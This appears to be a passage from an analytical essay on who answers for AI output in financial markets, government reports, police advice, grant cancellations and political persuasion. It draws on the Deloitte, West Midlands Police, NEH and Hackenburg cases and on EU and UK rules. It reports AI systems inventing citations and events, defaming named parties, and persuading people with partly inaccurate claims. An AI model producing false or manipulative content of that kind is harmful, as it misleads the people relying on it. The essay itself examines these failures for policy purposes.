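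Somebody must therefore be responsible for the boundary across the whole market. Only exchanges and regulators have the authority, and they are still building the capacity. From March 2027, British financial firms will have to report which outside suppliers they depend on, so the Bank of England should be able to see if forty funds rely on the same model. The Bank already answers to Parliament, whose Treasury Committee accused it of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejected the charge. In October the Chancellor asked the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to consider the risks of agentic applications, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026). If agents caused a crash, members of parliament could ask what the Bank had done about that request.

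### Chatbots outside the rules

Savers can also move their money together because they have asked the same chatbot. In Britain, a tool that gives general financial information instead of a recommendation for a particular person falls outside financial regulation altogether. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that this regulatory boundary may eventually have to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament.

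A saver who loses money after bad advice from a regulated adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. A saver who loses money after asking a general-purpose chatbot where to put her pension usually can't do this, and she may not realise it until something goes wrong.

Formally, a person made the decision in her case, because she moved the money herself. Under the case-by-case view, that would count as human control, although she had authority over her pension but perhaps very little ability to judge what she had read. The institutional view doesn't help either, because no bank or adviser gave her the chatbot. That leaves the developer, which can correct a wrong answer for all users but has never promised to give financial advice. She could try a consumer law claim if the developer had misled her about the product.

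The danger to the market comes from many people acting on the same answer. If a rumour spreads about a bank and 200,000 of its customers ask the same chatbot whether their savings are safe, a slightly worrying answer could cause a run, even if it is accurate. The Financial Policy Committee worries that autonomous systems could make deposits move faster in such cases and leave less time to respond.

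Early warnings would help. Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, said that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. But those rules apply only to firms the FCA regulates. The bank would have to report that its agent had nearly sent customers a false alarm, while the chatbot's developer would not have to tell the FCA that it had sent one to 200,000 people.

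## Accountability when AI output informs policy or sways public opinion

A chatbot can frighten 200,000 savers about their bank even if nobody at the company that built it has read its answer. A government report may contain text from the same model, but a person or firm normally puts their name on the report before anyone acts on it. They thereby adopt the output, which means they present it as their own work and accept questions about it. If an identifiable person has adopted the output, a forum at least knows whom to question.

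### A report with invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department wanted independent assurance that the system followed the law. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist, and Paoli (2025) reports that it also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

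In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained that it had used AI at two stages. It first used a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code, after setting out the risks and getting the employment department's approval. Shortly before delivering the report, staff used ChatGPT and the firm's own assistant to shorten a summary of Deanna Amato's Robodebt case and to "complete and format" the citations. The letter mentions the department's consent only for the code analysis.

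Formatting footnotes needs approval, even though it sounds minor, because a model allowed to complete a citation can also fill in a missing title or journal, or make one up. A decision boundary for the project should therefore have covered the footnotes as well as the code.

Deloitte's staff reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others. A welfare academic spotted the false references and told a journalist. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, then gave Deloitte until the end of the day to respond.

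The firm's account changed over the next few weeks. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the output in line with their training and Deloitte's policies. On 14 October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the head of the department, and Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Neither letter names the person who approved the footnotes. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, roughly 22 per cent of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

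The department said the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. Deloitte had sold the report as its own work, so it had little basis for blaming ChatGPT. The department received an explanation, an apology and a partial refund. The jobseekers whose payments depended on the system had no contract with Deloitte and no say in whether the refund was enough.

### Police advice on a football match

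In Birmingham, the person in charge did not know that his staff had used AI. On 16 October 2025, after advice from West Midlands Police, a safety advisory group recommended banning away fans from Aston Villa's match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Birmingham City Council runs the group with the police and other bodies. The match took place on 6 November without away fans.

The force had argued that Maccabi fans were unusually dangerous, mainly because of disorder at a match in Amsterdam a year earlier. The Home Secretary asked Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, to examine the evidence. Cooke’s (2026) *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* listed eight inaccuracies in a written report the force gave the group on 24 October. One was a reference to a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took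 place. Someone at the force told his inspectors that the reference came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

The invented match can't have caused the original recommendation, because it first appeared eight days later. By then the ban had provoked public criticism, and the group was supposed to be considering the matter afresh. But AI material had reached the group earlier. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a senior officer sent a letter on 10 October containing questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. One claim was that people were thrown into the river, but Dutch police told Cooke that the one person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter.

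Several people could have caught the errors. The officer in charge of tactics prepared the report of 24 October, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Some of the material never passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The advisory group asked for a clearer justification but did not test the one it received, although much of what happened in Amsterdam was on the public record. The council, which issues the stadium's safety certificate, was formally responsible for the decision.

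The chief constable, Craig Guildford, then had to answer to parliament's Home Affairs Committee. On 1 December he told it that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and blamed a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because his staff had not told him about the unauthorised use of Copilot. It still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because he had had five weeks to find out after MPs first asked him about AI.

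Guildford announced his retirement on 16 January 2026. According to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, the local police and crime commissioner could have dismissed him but did not. The commissioner said Guildford had acted with honour, and three days later referred him to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police. Wood (2026), in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*, reported that Guildford left with almost £60,000.

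On 26 August the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a member of staff. It sees signs of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, one of the officers and the member of staff. They allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The misconduct notices may not lead to disciplinary hearings. A panel could bar Guildford from policing but can no longer dismiss him.

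So far this doesn't look like a moral crumple zone, because the investigation reaches from the person who ran the searches to the former chief. It also went faster than in the Robodebt case. Inspectors with access to about 200 documents identified the main errors within three months of the ban, while the people involved still remembered most of what had happened.

### The grants that ChatGPT flagged

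The clearest court ruling on who answers for AI output in policy comes from New York. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) directed the cuts.

DOGE staff used ChatGPT to look for humanities grants that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that they asked it, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and wanted a yes or no with a short explanation, in under 120 characters. They didn't define DEI in the request. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that the staff acknowledged they had not examined any applications. One of the grants they labelled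 as DEI was for an anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

DOGE put the signature of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, on the cancellation letters. The law firm LCW notes that DOGE overrode the recommendations of the NEH's leaders. McDonald testified that he did not consider the anthology DEI, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

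Scholars' organisations and authors sued, and on 7 May 2026 the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) describes the cuts as the largest mass termination of grants in the NEH's history. She held that they discriminated on the basis of viewpoint, in breach of the First Amendment, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants.

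The government had argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Judge McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). According to the SDNY Blog, this was because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Air Canada's defence of its chatbot failed on the same principle, but now a federal court has applied it to a government and a constitutional right.

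McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. When she ruled, it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

McDonald's signature meant very little. Romanchuk and Bondar's test requires an owner to have both authority and capacity. McDonald had the formal position and understood the grants, but he did not make the decision. Fox and Cavanaugh made it without legal authority and without reading the applications. The court could still hold the government to account because the lawsuit gave the scholars access to documents and sworn testimony. Without those, anyone reading a letter would have thought McDonald had made the decision.

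| Case | Whose name was on it | Who checked the AI output | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report | Deloitte | Deloitte's staff, who missed some errors | Deloitte, with an apology and a partial refund |
| Police advice in Birmingham | Senior officers, with approval from the top of the force | Nobody adequately; the intelligence unit did not validate all of it | The chief constable, before MPs; five people remain under investigation |
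| Humanities grants | The NEH's acting chairman, whose signature DOGE added | DOGE staff, without reading the applications | The government, in court |

### What a signature misses

In each of these cases, somebody could find the mistake by checking the output against another source, such as a library catalogue, a fixture list or a grant application. It is harder to notice what an AI system has left out.

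Suppose a minister must decide how the benefits office should recover small debts, and 4,000 people have replied to a public consultation. An official asks an AI system to summarise the replies and set out the options. The summary is accurate and offers three repayment schedules, but it omits a suggestion from 80 people to write off debts under £50 because collecting them costs more than it brings in. The minister reads the summary carefully and approves the second schedule. She can answer for choosing it over the other two, but nobody decided against writing off the debts under £50.

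In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI systems often shape a decision before anyone appears to make it. They help define what the decision is about, for example by turning need into a predicted cost, and they make some futures look realistic while hiding others. Ji also criticises research on human oversight for focusing on the official who uses the system, when the person affected by the decision may need a chance to question how it was framed. The paper is a philosophical preprint, mostly about life choices such as careers, so it does not estimate how often this happens in government.

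Santoro raises the same concern with his oversight fallacy, noting that many troubling results come from systems that work exactly as designed. In the humanities case, ChatGPT could have classified every description consistently, and the officials would still have learned nothing about whether the projects were any good, because they had not asked about that.

People also leave out evidence without AI. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026) records the Home Secretary telling MPs that West Midlands Police spoke to Dutch police but not to forces in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully. People, not software, chose which forces to call. Cooke attributed this kind of one-sidedness to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. An AI search can reinforce that habit, because someone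 who asks only for reports of violence will mostly get reports of violence.

The minister could ask for a short note alongside the summary, listing the questions put to the system, the sources it could use, and the options officials considered and dropped. An official who knows the subject could also list the options before seeing the AI's list. Somebody could then read a random sample of the replies. If 2 per cent of them suggest writing off small debts, a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Reading the sample takes a day or two, which is reasonable for a policy that will affect thousands of people.

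### Conversations that change minds

If a political party sets up a chatbot to win votes, the party has adopted the chatbot's statements as its own, and voters can hold the party to account for them. But many people now put political questions to general-purpose chatbots in private. The developer has not read the answers and usually warns that they may be wrong. A user who comes to agree with an answer doesn't become responsible for what the chatbot told her.

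Conversations with AI can change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement about that issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and whether it used personal information about the participant.

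Personalising the argument made less than one point of difference. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Combining the most effective methods shifted opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Roughly 30 per cent of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate. In general, the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

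About 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. The participants were paid to hold a conversation that most people would never start, and no opponent argued back, so these figures overstate the effect a chatbot would have in an election. They also measure agreement with a statement, which is easier to change than a vote.

A June 2026 preprint, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, suggests that expert performance is no longer a useful upper limit on how persuasive AI can be. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity. The donation result is more interesting because giving money goes beyond reporting a changed opinion.

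In these experiments, the researchers told the models what to argue for. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, so its effect on any issue is probably much smaller and may be close to zero, but far more people use it.

### A change with no claimant

Suppose 10 million people ask the same chatbot about a referendum on rent control. Its answers contain no false statements, but they usually put the arguments in favour first and explain them a little better. As a result, one user in 200 votes Yes instead of No. Those 50,000 people change the margin by 100,000 votes.

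None of those 50,000 has an obvious claim. A user who voted Yes can't know whether she would have voted No otherwise. If about half of the 10 million voted Yes, the chance that the chatbot changed her vote is about 1 per cent, and a civil court normally requires proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. She has also lost nothing that a court could value, and she may be happy with how she voted. The losing campaign has lost something, but it could not point to a wrong answer or a voter whom the chatbot had misled.

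A tribunal would have no single decision to review either. In the benefits office, it could look at a notice and decide whether the claimant owed the money. Here it would find 10 million conversations, and a fair-minded person might have written any one of them.

The effect shows up only in the average. To detect it, an investigator could randomly give some people the ordinary chatbot and others a version with the order of the arguments balanced, and then compare how they voted. For an experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d, at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about this many people:

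n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

p is the share of people who would vote Yes anyway. If p is 50 per cent and d is half a percentage point, n is about 157,000 people in each group. If d is three points, n is about 4,400. Developers and large platforms have enough users to run the larger experiment, but voters, journalists and losing campaigns do not.

Even so, somebody has made choices that a forum could examine. In Hackenburg's experiments, training and instructions had large effects, and a developer decides both. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions and then began publishing those instructions. Nobody at xAI had written or adopted the individual answers, but the company could trace the pattern to that change and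 explain it. A slight imbalance from training data would be much harder to trace.

### False statements about a named person

The law works best when a chatbot says something false about a specific person, who can then sue. Courts still disagree, or have yet to decide, whether the company behind the chatbot counts as having made the statement. Three cases show how much depends on where the words appeared and who read them.

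In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly told him that the American radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. The journalist soon realised this was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. She reasoned that a reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings, and had reason to doubt the answer, would not have taken it as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed. The case was a weak test of liability because the only known reader had not believed the statement. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

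Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a better claim. It sued Google in 2025 because the AI summary above Google's search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this, and it is asking for at least $110 million. Google put the summary at the top of its own page, and readers had no particular reason to doubt it. No court had decided the substance of the case by the end of 2025.

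The Hamburg regional court came closest to treating the developer as the adopter. Grok had wrongly posted on X that the German campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. In September 2025 the court issued a preliminary injunction that barred xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 if it did. It held xAI responsible because the company had adopted the claim as its own by letting it appear on Grok's public account.

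The Georgia and Hamburg rulings conflict less than they appear to. Walters sought damages under American law, which required him to prove fault, while Campact sought to stop the statement, which German law allows without fault. Also, only one reader saw the statement about Walters, in private, while anyone on X could read the one about Campact. Hamburg's approach therefore gives some help to people a chatbot defames in public, but it is uncertain how far a court would extend it to private answers. None of the three cases would help with the referendum, because an unbalanced account of rent control defames nobody.

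### When a publisher takes responsibility for the text

The EU AI Act deals with adoption directly. Article 50(4) applies to anyone who uses an AI system professionally to generate or alter text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is artificial. There is an exception for certain law enforcement uses, and a more important one for text that meets two conditions:

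- A person has reviewed the text, or it has gone through editorial control.
- A person or an organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement of the Act's high-risk rules did not cover them. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

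The exception makes sense because a newspaper that checks an AI draft and takes responsibility for it can correct the article, and its readers know whom to sue. A label would add little, and it might mislead people if the reporter had rewritten most of the draft. Websites that publish thousands of articles a day without anyone reading them first still have to label them, though whether they do may depend on enforcement.

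The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, which is the same weakness as in the benefits office. An EU consultancy that published a report with invented footnotes after an inadequate check would probably still claim the exception. The organisation, rather than a named individual, can hold editorial responsibility. Under the December 2025 first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling, publishers who rely on the exception would record who was responsible and when they approved the text. A regulator could then at least ask that person what they had checked.

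Labels may also do little to make AI-written messages less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by AI. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether or not readers were told who or what had written them. Disclosure can still be worthwhile, since people may want to know the source of what they are reading even if knowing it doesn't make the message less persuasive.

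A chatbot's private answer probably isn't published text. Another part of Article 50 requires developers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, but the voters in the referendum already knew they were.

### Duties for the system as a whole

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to covering the referendum case because nobody has to claim individual harm. It imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. They must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. An independent auditor checks their compliance each year. Approved researchers can request data, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide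 turnover.

The European Commission can hold platforms accountable at the system level. In December 2024, it opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, after Romania's constitutional court had annulled the first round of a presidential election amid concerns about online manipulation. The Commission did not need any voter to prove that a video had changed their vote.

It is less clear whether the DSA covers chatbots. The Act regulates services that carry, store or help people find other people's material, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. Three situations need separate treatment:

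- A chatbot built into a designated platform falls within that platform's risk assessment. The Commission relied on this in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into X's use of Grok, mainly over sexualised images.
- A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it.
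- A chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training is the hardest to fit into the Act's categories.

Even a designation of ChatGPT's search feature might not cover answers produced without a search. Users would see no difference between the two kinds of answer, so treating them differently would be hard to defend in practice.

The AI Act fills part of the remaining gap because it regulates models directly. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice for them lists harmful manipulation as one such risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. But the code is voluntary, and a slight imbalance in answers about rent control would probably not count as manipulation. Nobody has yet shown that enforcing either law would detect such an imbalance.

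### The free-expression objection

Wider duties could threaten free expression. A phrase like "negative effects on civic discourse" can cover almost any opinion a government dislikes, and a company facing a large fine has good reason to remove more than the law requires. Companies can also avoid the risk by having their chatbots refuse to discuss politics. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections, which protected the company but left users with less information. People have a right to seek out one-sided arguments, and no one is wronged when a chatbot explains the case for rent control well.

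This concern has a precedent in the humanities case, where federal officials used a vague category and a quick AI classification to penalise projects for their viewpoint. An official with power over chatbots could do something similar by treating one side's arguments as a risk to public debate.

Supporters of wider duties reply that disclosure and audits do not restrict any viewpoint. A developer could publish its model's standing instructions, as xAI did, and tell an auditor when it changes them. The auditor could ask the chatbot for the best case for and against rent control, then compare the length, accuracy and persuasive effect of the answers. The developer would have to publish the results but would not have to change the answers, and users who disliked what they learned could switch to another chatbot.

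This reply is partly persuasive, but disclosure isn't always neutral. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a US appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law probably compelled platforms to speak on controversial questions. A published score for political bias could have a similar effect, because somebody must decide which issues to test and what a balanced answer looks like. On some questions the evidence favors one side, and a developer might weaken accurate answers to get a better score.

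A duty to disclose facts about how a chatbot works is therefore much easier to justify than a duty to make its answers balanced. These facts include the chatbot's instructions, the dates of changes, and the method and results of any persuasion tests the developer has run. An auditor can check them without deciding who is right about rent control. A duty to reduce "negative effects" requires that judgement, so it needs narrower wording and a court that can overrule the regulator. Disclosure alone would let the losing campaign, and everyone else, ask a named company why its chatbot had put one side first, though it wouldn't restore the campaign's 50,000 lost votes.
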